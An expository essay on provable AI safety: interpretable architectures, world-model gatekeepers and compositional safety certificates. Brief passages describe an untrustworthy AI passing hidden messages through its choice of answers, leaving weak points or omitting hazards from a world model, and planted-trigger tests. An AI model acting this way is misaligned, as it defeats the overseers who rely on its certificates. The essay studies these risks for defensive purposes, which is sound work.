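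Developers can apply after-the-fact interpretability tools to a model that already exists, but they must commit to an interpretable architecture before training, the most expensive stage. If the design turns out badly, they lose that money. This favours small changes that leave the rest of the training recipe alone, such as replacing one type of layer with a bilinear one or adding a concept layer at the end. Developers might adopt such changes for commercial reasons, since correcting a faulty output without retraining saves money. But a business that only wants fewer complaints has no reason to care whether most of the model is understandable, and a rare and dangerous behaviour could be in the part that isn't.

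### What the route would have to show at frontier scale

To support the argument, designers would first have to name a dangerous behaviour and show a structure that excludes it for every setting of the parameters, while still letting the network do the work people want. The linear rule excludes parity in this way, but it also excludes too many useful functions. Invariance to a protected characteristic is the closest existing case, and it works because ignoring an input has a simple algebraic form. Nobody has yet found such a form for avoiding deception or the pursuit of a goal the designers did not intend.

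Without a limit of that kind, the claim would have to rest on the explanations, which can be tested by whether they help people predict the model's behavior. People given the built-in explanations would write down in advance what the model will do on inputs unlike any used in training. They would have to predict better than people who have seen only the model's past answers, and better than people who use the best after-the-fact tools on an ordinary model of equal ability. The second comparison shows what categorical networks add, because those tools will exist whether or not anyone builds such networks. An adversary should pick some of the inputs, since a model that misbehaves only when it meets a trigger looks normal on average cases.

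A harder test would use a planted trigger. One team would train two models with the same architecture, giving one a hidden behaviour like the response to 17, and a second team would try to identify that model by examining only the parts. If the second team could not, the architecture would have failed on the sum and parity problem at full size. The test should also use measures of success that were not used in training, because a network optimised for an interpretability measure may learn to score well on it without becoming interpretable.

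Performance also needs a fair comparison, against the strongest available models at equal compute. Steerling's results come from models of eight billion parameters or fewer, and the χ-net's come from experiments on digits. No categorical architecture has yet been compared this way at a size that would interest a frontier developer.

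## The argument for checking AI against a world model

The world-model route relies on a proof that, according to a model of an AI system's surroundings, the system's actions will have acceptable outcomes. Unlike the architecture route, it doesn't depend on what people can learn from a network's insides.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They model the environment because it may be simpler than the network. The rules of chess fit on a page, for example, but nobody can write down on a page how a strong chess program picks its moves. They say that which of the two is easier to model in a given domain is an empirical question. They also doubt that testing alone can ever be enough, because a failed test proves that a system has a fault, but a passed test covers only the inputs somebody tried.

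### Three components and a gate

The framework has three components. The *world model* describes what could happen after each action the AI might take. The *specification* states which outcomes are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of a bad one. The *verifier* works out whether the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model allows.

Formally, a world model is a function

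m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

where S is the set of states of the world, A the set of actions and O the set of things the AI can observe. The symbol Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets. Given a state and an action, the model returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. If the modellers know the odds, the set contains one distribution. If they don't, it contains every distribution they can't rule out, an approach known as *imprecise probability*. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of an AI's policy and a world model. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range.

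Suppose a neural network runs the generators on a small island. The generators can meet demand in most hours, and a battery can cover a shortfall for up to two hours. In the world model, the chance of a shortfall in the next hour is between zero and 1%, whatever has happened before. An hour without a shortfall gives the network time to refill the battery, and a third consecutive hour of shortfall causes a blackout. The specification is that the chance of a blackout within a year must be at most 1%.

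One kind of proof gives each situation a score: 0 with a full battery, 0.0001 after one hour of shortfall, 0.01 after two, and 1 once there has been a blackout. With a full battery, the average score after the next hour is at worst 0.01 × 0.0001, or one millionth. After one hour of shortfall it is at worst 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and after two it is at worst 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so it doesn't rise in either case. The average score therefore grows by at most a millionth an hour and is at most 0.00876 after the 8,760 hours of a year. Since a blackout scores 1 and nothing scores below 0, the chance of a blackout is no higher than the average score. That chance is therefore under 0.9%, so the specification holds.

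These four scores are a *certificate*, meaning something anyone can check that implies the system meets its specification. Checking it takes three multiplications and a proof that the network refills the battery whenever it can.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of his programme at ARIA, proposed a *gatekeeper* that would let an AI system operate only if it came with a valid certificate of this kind. Some AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and others would search for proofs. A training process would turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. People would audit the world model, and a simple, verified program would check the certificates, so nobody would need to trust the AI that found the proof. In a 2026 podcast interview, *Alignment with Awakening* (The Cognitive Revolution), Dalrymple compared unsafe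 AI to uranium, which engineers put in a containment vessel so that they can use it.

### Proof and prediction

Checking the network against a world model covers more possibilities than testing it in a simulator. A simulator of the island would run the network through randomly drawn years of shortfalls. Ten thousand simulated years without a blackout would be good evidence, but only for the chance of shortfall that the programmer chose. The certificate covers every chance of shortfall that the model allows, including chances that change from hour to hour in the worst possible way.

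In 2026, Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the kind of model he wants is meant to answer questions of proof, such as whether one can prove that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. He said it is "not a simulator" and nobody should expect it to predict the weather 15 years ahead. So the chaos that prevents long-range weather forecasts doesn't rule out a world model, although it can make the bounds loose.

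Elsewhere in machine learning, "world model" usually means a network's learned ability to predict what will happen next. Dalrymple and colleagues put a trained black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale of world models, at level 1 of 5. Level 3 is for models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is for models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

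According to Dalrymple (2026), a proof's underlying assumptions must be symbolic and open to human inspection, but the rest of the proof may use a neural network if it also bounds the network's error. For example, the equations for fluid flow can be very hard to solve, but once a network has proposed a solution, one can put it into the equations and measure how far it is from satisfying them.

The island's certificate protects against blackouts only if the arithmetic is right and several other conditions hold. The model has to include every way a blackout could happen, and its definition of "blackout" has to include the harm people care about. Someone has to find and check proofs for much larger grids. The controller running on the island has to be the one in the proof. The AI systems that could do serious damage also have to go through the gate.

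### What the model leaves out

Suppose that storms cause most of the island's shortfalls, and that an hour of shortfall has a 50% chance of being followed by another. With a full battery, the chance of shortfalls in all of the next three hours is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, and the island has about twenty blackouts a year. The certificate is still valid for the model it was proved in, but that model doesn't describe this island.

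Andrew Dickson's first of five objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs work on systems of symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is at best a guarantee about a simplified and uncertain picture of it. Nora Ammann, who helped write the framework, replied to him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agreed that no model is perfect but argued that it doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate if it does, even though the model leaves the exact temperature open. The aim is a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows everything that can really happen and perhaps a good deal that can't.

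A cautious modeller of the island would allow for up to a 50% chance of a shortfall in the hour after another shortfall. The model would then be true of the stormy island, but no controller could meet the specification under it with a two-hour battery. The battery would have to last 14 hours. If the real chance were 10%, four hours would be enough, and the other ten would be needed only because the modeller didn't know that. The less modellers know, the more possibilities their model has to allow for, and the less anyone can prove from it.

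A commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and useful. That is too strong for a power grid, where engineers can bound demand and equipment failure from experience, but it is closer to the truth for people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them. This works for the island because a household can't draw more current than its fuse allows. Another commenter asked how anyone would do this for a person talking to an AI that can exploit human psychology, where no comparable limit applies. If the model allows every possible reaction, nothing useful can be proved, and any narrower set might leave out the reaction that matters.

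Biology is also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an application that would screen DNA sequences and verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a bound. Dickson pointed out that simulating twenty minutes in the life of a single minimal cell was a leading achievement in 2022, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared a similar demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A reader of Dickson's post objected that the real proposals are narrower, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues contains both the narrow proposal and the broad one. By 2026 Dalrymple preferred the narrow kind. He said one could verify that a robot factory makes only protective masks, but would not verify that a genetic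 code isn't a virus.

He is more hopeful about infrastructure because the best scientific theories are short. Engineering designs and the proofs about them can be too complex for anyone to follow, but he expects the proofs to rest on scientific assumptions that people can just about comprehend. He thinks science already has roughly the right models at the scale of human infrastructure. This is plausible for the physics of a power grid, but a blackout may also depend on which line sags over which tree, and no theory contains that. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note in their own paper that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

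Their more general reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. They add that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The first point is right and is a good reason to write assumptions down. The second is weaker, because an attacker needs to understand only one route to the harm, while the defenders' model has to cover them all. The attacker's understanding might also be in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

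Errors in the model also do more damage when an AI optimises against it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that learns its way around a warehouse mainly by using one corridor. It then finds a shortcut, and its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that use it. Searching for better routes leads the robot to places where its model is too optimistic. Delgrange wants agents to keep measuring how well their learned model matches the environment, so that the verifier can mark such a route as uncertified. One existing technique keeps every model that fits the data so far and accepts a change of behaviour only if all of them predict an improvement, but it needs a lot of data and does not yet scale to general settings.

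### Watching for errors after deployment

Dalrymple and colleagues describe how doubt about the model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the island's model has a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong in each hour, the proved property holds with probability at least 99.8% over a day but only 42% over a year. It therefore helps to verify a system for a short period and renew the verification before the period runs out. If the renewal fails, the system shuts down or goes into a safe mode. The value of ε has to come from experience with the model, since the proof doesn't provide it.

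Ammann and Dalrymple also both want run-time monitoring, in which a program compares incoming data with the model and hands over to a more conservative backup system when they disagree. If the island's model is right, two shortfalls in a row should begin in about one hour in ten thousand, or about once a year. If this happens five times in a month, the monitor should switch to the backup. Monitoring is useful even with a certificate, because the certificate holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks the model against the data. The commenter who found useful over-approximations laughable missed this; they approved of monitoring but thought it pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. Because the certificate depends on the model, its 0.9% isn't the island's actual risk of a blackout. The monitor will detect a slow change in the weather, but it may be too late for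 the first great storm, which could black out the island after three hours.

### Writing down the harm

Suppose the specification defines a blackout as an hour in which the island's demand exceeds its supply. A controller could avoid blackouts under this definition by disconnecting a whole district whenever supply ran low, and its certificate would be valid. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary circumstances can stop tracking it once a powerful optimiser targets the measure.

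They sketch a definition of harm to close such gaps. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have caused a better one. Disconnecting the district would then count as harm if the default is to have power and another choice would have kept the power on. They admit that applying this definition in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

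Dalrymple suggests bounding the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The strength of this bound depends on what "doing nothing" means. If human operators would go on running the island's grid, the bound compares the AI with them. If nobody would balance the grid, almost every blackout would have happened anyway, so the bound rules out very little.

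The task is easier when the specification concerns the whole system. Nobody can formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian, but people can define a collision or a blackout. They can't define "harmful advice" from a chatbot in the same way, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. One could instead forbid the chatbot to give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dickson adds that misinformation may be impossible to define cleanly, since a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

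Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so theirs is no worse off. This is a fair reply about the difficulty of writing such a statement. But a certificate also encourages people to rely on the system, so a mistake in the specification may do more harm.

Even a good specification leaves the AI some freedom. Many generator schedules would keep the island's risk under 1%, and an untrustworthy AI could use its choice among them to pass a hidden message or leave a weak point to exploit later. In 2026 Dalrymple proposed giving the AI only problems with unique answers. People would add tiebreakers, perhaps fifty of them, choosing the cheapest schedule, then the one that switches generators least often, and so on until the AI can prove that only one best answer remains. The AI can then only give that answer or withhold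 it. However, the answer may still be dangerous if the problem is posed wrongly, for example if the world model leaves out a hazard.

### Finding and checking proofs

The island's battery has four situations to check, but a grid with a hundred substations, each working or failed, has about 10³⁰, and someone must also prove that the network responds properly in all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof concise enough for people to read, and they consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. At level 8, a search of the possible cases comes with a known limit on how much it has missed. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure.

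Dickson read the proponents as promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe corrected this in a comment, noting that the specification may itself contain probabilities, as the island's does. Whether a bound on the failure rate is worth having still depends on the stakes. Many places could live with a 1% chance of a blackout each year, but, as Dickson remarks, it is much less interesting to know that a DNA synthesiser will make a dangerous pathogen only 1% of the time.

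Ammann describes a way to prove less and still be safe, using two controllers. The advanced one may do anything as long as the simpler backup could still bring the system back to safety. On the island, the neural network could run the battery down to save fuel if the backup would still have time to start the spare generators. The verifier then only has to check a couple of steps ahead. Someone must still prove that the backup works, but it can be much simpler than a neural network.

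AI can help a great deal with proofs because a checker of a few hundred lines will reject a wrong one, however clever the system that wrote it. Nothing like a proof checker exists for world models. If an AI helps to write a world model and leaves out a hazard, by mistake or on purpose, people can find the omission only by auditing the model or comparing it with later data. Dalrymple imagines thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists doing that auditing with AI assistance. Dickson accepts that better AI will probably help with theorem proving, but doubts that it will help much with modelling and specification until it is superintelligent, which he thinks would be too late.

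### The machine in the control room

Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in a proof. Its wiring might differ from the design, or someone might have tampered with it. Engineers proved that the software of NASA's Perseverance lander was free of certain faults, but not that the craft would land on Mars. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. On the island, even a flawless controller would fail if a faulty meter always showed a full battery.

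Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend verification to the hardware, starting with simple sensors and processors that are guaranteed to reveal tampering or failure, and building larger systems out of them. Dickson thinks that any such guarantee would need continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. His case is strong for a chatbot, because its users can't see what is running, but the island's utility can open the cabinet and look. It is easiest to check that a machine matches its proof when the people who rely on the certificate also own the equipment.

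### Who goes through the gate

One reply to many of these objections is to stay within narrow domains. Dalrymple wanted early applications, such as balancing electricity grids, that scientists already understand in principle and that don't depend too sensitively on starting conditions. The island meets those criteria, unlike chatbots and new viruses. But people most fear general systems that talk to people, write software and make plans, and these are much harder to model. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of general AI, and he doubts that narrow verified systems could compete with general ones.

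One commenter on Ammann's post asked how much economically valuable work would remain if people used dangerous AI only for tasks with verifiably unique answers. In a 2026 interview, Dalrymple guessed that such tasks generate around 5 to 12% of GDP, but he didn't explain how he arrived at that range. Even at 12%, a developer who kept to these tasks would give up most of the market. The plan therefore depended on governments requiring everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous to follow the same method or an equivalent one. Dalrymple no longer thinks this is feasible.

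Without such an agreement, a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems it checks. The island's verified controller would not stop an unverified AI elsewhere from attacking the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that verified software would make infrastructure much harder to attack, and this may be the strongest argument for the approach if most AI is never checked by a gatekeeper. The approach would still have to improve on what the island's engineers would have done without it, since they already had reasons to avoid blackouts.

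### Where composition helps

No team could write a model of a national grid in one piece. Composition would let many teams each write a part and then join the parts, as long as they share a mathematical language. Dalrymple wanted models from different fields to connect too, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the demand for power in a grid model. A team that had audited a model of one transformer could reuse that model wherever the transformer appears.

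Composition could also split the proofs. The verifier would check each substation under a stated assumption about what its neighbours send it, then check that the neighbours satisfy that assumption, instead of checking 10³⁰ combinations. This is called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Whether the separate certificates combine into one for the whole system depends on how the parts are joined, and Dalrymple's 2024 document lists as an open question whether safety proofs can be combined this way. Another problem is that some parts, such as a network that recognises objects, have no specification of their own. Researchers have worked on methods that infer one from what the rest of the system requires.

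None of this guarantees that the model is accurate. Suppose a cable joins the island to a neighbour. If one island's model assumes that at most 10 megawatts will flow through the cable and the other's allows 20, combining the models will expose the mismatch. But if a storm can hit both islands at once and neither model includes it, the combined model will leave it out too. Auditing doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If a grid model has a thousand parts and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. Somebody also has to decide whether cutting off a district counts as a blackout, however well the parts fit together.

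## How safety certificates compose when systems are joined

In 1985 Amir Pnueli formulated assume-guarantee reasoning, a method of checking each part of a system under an assumption about what the other parts will send it. It is now a central tool of model checking, which means verifying a model of a system against a specification.

In April 2026 Capucci and Myers restated the method in terms of lenses. Their work is the most direct link so far between categorical cybernetics and the verification that the world-model route needs. They noticed that a machine with a safety certificate is a Moore machine in which each set is marked with its acceptable elements and the maps must respect those markings. Since Moore machines and wiring diagrams are both lenses, certificates join in the same way as the machines do.

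### Two conditions on a machine

Call a Moore machine's view map v and its update map u. A certificate adds three yes-or-no properties. The property φ picks out the safe states. The *assumption* α picks out the inputs that the environment may send, and the *guarantee* γ picks out the outputs that the machine may produce. The certificate is valid if, for every state s and input i,

φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

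φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s)).

If a machine is in a safe state and receives an allowed input, its next state is also safe, and in any safe state its output meets the guarantee. It is enough to check these conditions for a single step, because the same argument then applies to each later step. A machine that starts safe therefore stays safe as long as its inputs are allowed.

### The rule for joining machines

The wiring also needs a certificate, which has two conditions. First, the machines' guarantees, together with the assumption on outside inputs, must imply every machine's assumption. Second, the machines' guarantees must imply whatever the joined system guarantees to the outside. Capucci and Myers prove that if every machine and the wiring meet their conditions, the joined system is also a certified machine, and it is safe when all its parts are. It can then be part of a larger system, so engineers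 could certify a street, then a district, then an island.

Safety certificates still compose when two machines feed each other, even though the safety of each depends on the safety of the other. A Moore machine's output depends only on its current state, so if both machines are safe now, both send allowed outputs now, and both are safe at the next step. Both therefore stay safe as long as they both start safe.

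The rule also reduces the checking needed after a repair. In a grid of a hundred substations, if a utility replaced one substation's controller with a neural network that met the old assumption and guarantee, the utility would not have to recheck the other ninety-nine.

### Two machines that feed each other

Two machines, A and B, each store a number s, output it, and update it to 0.5s + c·i, where i is the input and c is a fixed positive number that sets how strongly the input counts. A state is safe if it lies between −1 and 1. Starting from a safe state, the new state is farthest from 0 when s is 1 or −1 and the input has the same sign, which puts it at a distance of 0.5 + c|i|. The machine therefore stays safe as long as |i| is at most 0.5/c.

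Suppose c is 0.4 for both. Each machine then tolerates inputs up to 1.25 and guarantees outputs of at most 1. Since 1 is less than 1.25, the wiring check passes and the pair stays safe when each takes the other's output as its input. If both start at 1, their states go to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. The joined system's eigenvalues, the factors by which its basic patterns of movement grow or shrink at each step, are 0.5 + c and 0.5 − c, which here are 0.9 and 0.1. Both are below 1, so the pair settles to zero from any starting point.

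When c is 0.8, each machine tolerates inputs only up to 0.625, but the other may send up to 1, so the check fails. The failure is correct here, because the largest eigenvalue is 1.3 and the states go from 1 to 1.3 to 1.69 and keep growing without limit. Yet either machine alone, with no input, still halves its state at every step. The diverging pair described at the start, which went from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25, is the same example with c equal to 1.

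The check can also fail on a pair that is safe. Let c be 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The largest eigenvalue is 0.5 + √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.9, so the pair settles, as the first one did. But A still tolerates inputs only up to 0.625, and B still guarantees only that its outputs stay within 1, so the check fails. It passes if B's safe range is narrowed to |s| ≤ 0.5. B then tolerates inputs up to (0.5 − 0.25)/0.2 = 1.25, which covers everything A can send, and B's outputs of at most 0.5 are within what A tolerates. Any limit for B from 0.4 to 0.625 would work. When c is 0.8 for both machines, no pair of limits works.

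The rule only checks limits that somebody proposes. A person can find limits for two machines by trial and error, but for a thousand, finding them is most of the work. Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding them in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. They measure each part's *resilience*, the largest disturbance under which it still meets its own specification, and use it to adjust the assumptions and guarantees of all the parts round by round. The 0.625 that A tolerates is a resilience in this sense.

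A simple version of the idea solves the last example in one round. A tolerates 0.625, so B must stay within 0.625, and at that limit B tolerates inputs up to about 1.56, more than A ever sends. When c is 0.8 for both, the same procedure requires B to stay within 0.625, then A within 0.39, then B within 0.24, and never finishes. Monir and colleagues prove that, for two parts, their method is correct and finds the largest possible assumptions among ball-shaped sets. They also extend it to networks with any number of parts and demonstrate it on small linear systems and a nonlinear model of a direct-current microgrid.

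Some safe systems, including the thermostat and its room, have no suitable limits. Together, the thermostat and room keep the temperature between 16 and 23 degrees. To certify them with the joining rule, the room would need a range of safe temperatures that doesn't depend on the thermostat's state. No such range works, because the room leaves it if the heater is on at the top of the range or off at the bottom. Capucci and Myers allow the assumption on a machine's input to depend on the machine's own output, so one can assume that the heater is off whenever the room is at its hottest. But the thermostat's guarantee can refer only to the thermostat's output, which is sometimes "on" and sometimes "off", so it doesn't imply that assumption.

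The room stays safe because of a relation between its temperature and the heater setting, and the rule can't express such a relation. Somebody has to certify the room and heater together as a single machine, whose safe states are the fourteen combinations of temperature and heater setting that occur in its cycle. This is simple enough for a thermostat. But many controllers work by responding to the thing they control, so the rule is probably more useful for joining units that already include their controllers, such as islands with their own batteries, than for certifying a controller separately from the system it controls.

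### Certificates from a simpler model

Capucci and Myers also prove a rule for moving a certificate from a simple model to a detailed one. It requires a map σ from detailed states to simple states, with matching translations of inputs and outputs. Updating the detailed machine and then applying σ must give the same result as applying σ first and then updating the simple machine. If the simple machine has a certificate, the detailed machine has one whose safe states are those that σ sends to safe states of the simple machine.

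Suppose a machine stores two numbers, x and y, and at each step halves both and adds half of c·i to each. Their sum then halves and gains c·i at each step, which is exactly machine A's rule. The certificate for A therefore shows that x + y stays between −1 and 1 as long as the inputs are within A's tolerance. It doesn't bound x and y separately, so a state with x at 1,000 and y at −1,000 counts as safe.

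The requirement on σ is strict. If y kept 0.6 of its value at each step instead of half, the next sum would depend on how the current sum was split between x and y, and the map would no longer work. A modeller could treat the extra 0.1y as another input and assume a limit on it, but somebody would then have to guarantee that limit. The rule also connects one mathematical model to another, so measurements are still needed to check whether the detailed model describes the real grid.

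### Lyapunov functions

The certificates so far give no guarantee about what happens after a single forbidden input. Engineers usually want a machine to recover, and to know how far a disturbance can push it. For systems that change continuously, they often answer both questions with a *Lyapunov function*, which *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) describes as an energy-like quantity that measures how far a system is from the states people want. If the quantity never increases as the system runs, a system that starts close to those states stays close. For a marble in a bowl, the quantity can be its energy, which friction lowers until the marble rests at the bottom. This method avoids solving the equations of motion, which often have no solution that anyone can write down.

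Capucci and Myers fit this method into the lens framework. A differential equation gives the rate at which a state changes instead of the next state, so they let the update map return a rate of change. The property they certify is input-to-state stability, which the control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. A system has it if its distance from equilibrium is never more than the sum of a term that fades with time and a term that depends on the largest input. Near an equilibrium, this holds exactly when the system has a Lyapunov function φ of the state x with

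dφ/dt ≤ α(a) − κ(φ(x)),

where a is the input, and α and κ both start at zero and increase. An input can add energy at a rate of at most α(a), while the system loses it at a rate of at least κ(φ(x)).

A continuous version of the two machines shows how such functions combine. Let each state change at the rate −0.5x + c·a and take φ = x². Some algebra gives

dφ/dt ≤ 2c²a² − ½x².

If each machine's input a is the other's state, adding the two inequalities shows that the total energy E changes at a rate of at most (2c² − ½)E. When c is 0.4, that limit is −0.18E, so the energy falls to zero. When c is 0.8, the limit is 0.78E, so the inequality doesn't show that the energy falls, and in fact the pair diverges. The boundary is at c = 0.5, as it was for the machines that moved in steps.

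Capucci and Myers track these gains with a function they call *slack*. It is attached to the wiring and measures how much of the parts' energy is needed to offset what they feed to one another. When engineers combine wirings, the slacks add. The joined system is stable if enough of the loss remains after subtracting the total slack. Sontag had already shown that stable systems can be joined in a chain, and Capucci and Myers recover this result as an example.

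The continuous case does not follow from the general theorem and had to be constructed separately. One reason is that an ordinary lens has no place for slack. Another is that the continuous case needs an ordering of energies and rates in which any difference in energy, however small, outranks any difference in rate, and the general definition doesn't accommodate this ordering.

### Random systems

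The framework also allows an update map that returns a probability distribution over next states. Certifying such a machine takes a rule for when a distribution counts as safe. One option is to require every possible next state to be safe. That is too strict for the island described earlier, where any hour can bring a shortfall and three in a row cause a blackout.

The island's certificate used scores instead of a yes or no, and limited how far the average score could rise in an hour. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) defines a *supermartingale* as a non-negative random quantity whose expected next value is never more than its current value. If such a quantity starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The island's score was not quite a supermartingale because its average could rise by a millionth an hour, so the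 certificate covered only a year.

Joining random machines raises a problem that deterministic ones don't have, because their randomness may be correlated. Capucci and Myers suggest combining the distributions of two random machines that run side by side as if they were independent. Suppose two neighbouring islands each have a 1% chance of a shortfall in the next hour. If the shortfalls are independent, the chance of both is 0.01%. If one storm causes both, the chance is 1%, a hundred times higher. A modeller who thinks of the storm can fix this by making it a third machine that sends its state to both islands.

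Capucci and Myers list random systems first among the examples they want to develop further. They consider it more decisive to extend their theory from certifying that a system stays in a safe set to certifying properties of a whole infinite run, such as "after every blackout, the power eventually returns". The usual method is to attach a small automaton that tracks whether the property holds, then find a supermartingale for the system and the automaton together. Capucci and Myers believe that their theory can be extended to cover this. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (July 2026) introduced supermartingales that can sometimes be negative, which substantially raised the success rate of a program that searches for these certificates. Assume-guarantee reasoning for random systems dates back to at least 2010, when Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues published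 a method that *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) cites.

### Joining systems and comparing them

The rules for joining machines and for moving certificates between models both come from a larger framework. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, start from two standard ways of describing how systems join. One treats each wiring pattern as an operation that takes several systems and returns one, and the other treats each system as an arrow from inputs to outputs. Neither, in its basic form, includes maps between systems. Many other researchers have concentrated on these maps rather than on how systems join.

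Such maps are common. The simplification σ above is one, and so is a run of a system, which is a map into the system from a clock, the machine that only counts 0, 1, 2 and so on. A Lyapunov function is another. Corfield (2025), in *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*, describes it as a map from a complicated system to a very simple stable one, such as a system in which nothing changes.

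Libkind and Myers use a *double category*, a structure with two kinds of arrow, one for joining systems and one for comparing them, and with squares that relate the two kinds. Suppose engineers have a simplified model of every substation, and the simplifications agree about what passes along the cables. The squares then guarantee that wiring the simplified substations together gives a valid simplification of the whole grid. Engineers don't have to compare the full grid with the simplified one directly, which would mean working with the system that was too large to check.

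Libkind and Myers use the same structure to describe systems that join in different ways, which helps anyone who wants to combine models from different fields. Moore machines join by wires, and other systems join by sharing variables. Two epidemic models, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered, may join by gluing their diagrams together where they share a group of people. This general approach also reduces the proofs needed for certificates. Someone who has a new kind of machine can define what its assumptions and guarantees look like and verify a short list of conditions, and Capucci and Myers's theorem then supplies both rules. The theorem doesn't cover every useful case, as the differential equations show.

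Some properties of a joined system don't follow from its parts in this way. When c is 0.8, neither A nor B can leave the range from −1 to 1 if it starts there and gets no input, but when joined they can grow without bound. Corfield expects the framework to record how far such properties fail to compose. That record would be useful, but it wouldn't prove that the system is safe.

Other category theorists are working on related problems. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) covers random systems, and *Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) covers controllers built in layers.

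### Certificates that neural networks learn

The joining rule needs a certificate for each part, and category theory doesn't provide a way to find one. Machine learning has made more progress on this problem, and *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the general method. Researchers sample a system's behaviour and train a small neural network on those samples to act as the certificate. A solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied, then searches for any state where the certificate's conditions fail. Usually, researchers add any such state to the training data and repeat the cycle.

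*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), partly funded by the Safeguarded AI programme, applied this to computer chip design. One of its examples is a buffer that repeatedly fills from 0 packets to 7 and then empties. The aim is to prove that the buffer will always become full again. The certificate gives each state a number that falls at every step on which the buffer isn't full. As the buffer fills, the numbers run 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. A whole number with a lower limit cannot keep falling, so the buffer must eventually be full.

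They tested the method on 194 tasks, made by varying the size of ten common hardware designs, with a five-hour limit for each task. The certificates were neural networks with two hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons. The method solved 180 tasks, compared with 156 for a leading commercial tool and 117 and 57 for the two best academic tools. In all but four tasks, the first trained network that reached the solver needed no correction. The method failed on every version of one design, a VGA display circuit, because training got stuck before the network fitted even the sampled data. The researchers chose the benchmark themselves and warn that it may not represent other workloads. The result is still impressive because the competing tools are mature, but the systems tested were digital circuits with exactly known rules, and only the certificates were neural networks.

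Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, certified neural networks that act as controllers. Their test environment is a square floor with nine rooms, and the state is the agent's position, given by two coordinates. The agent has to get from one corner room to the opposite corner without touching a wall, while random noise disturbs each step. When they tried to train and certify one network for the whole journey, they found no certificate.

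They then divided the journey into legs from room to room and trained a separate network with its own supermartingale for each, taking up to four hours per leg. Each leg ends in the region where the next begins, so the guarantee for one leg establishes the starting condition that the next assumes. Their algorithm chose a route of three legs. It could not use the most obvious route, through the bottom right room, because one of that route's legs could not be certified. The three chosen legs have guaranteed success rates of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to the 33% that the researchers report for the whole journey.

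This is good evidence that composition can produce a certificate where the direct method fails. It also shows how quickly such guarantees weaken as legs are added. To certify a chain of three legs at 99%, each leg would need about 99.7%, and in a chain of a hundred, each would need 99.99%. The 33% is a loose lower bound, though. In the simulated runs that Žikelić and colleagues plotted, the agent never hit a wall.

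Žikelić and colleagues also improved the bound. In a certificate of this kind, the score starts at no more than 1 and is at least λ at the walls, so the older argument gives a success rate of at least 1 − 1/λ. Their proof also uses the limited distance the agent can move per step, which means it needs many steps to reach a wall, and the fixed factor by which the expected score shrinks at each step. In their example, with λ at 100, this raises the guarantee from 99% to 99.87%. The improvement helps a great deal when systems are joined, because the guarantees for the parts are multiplied together.

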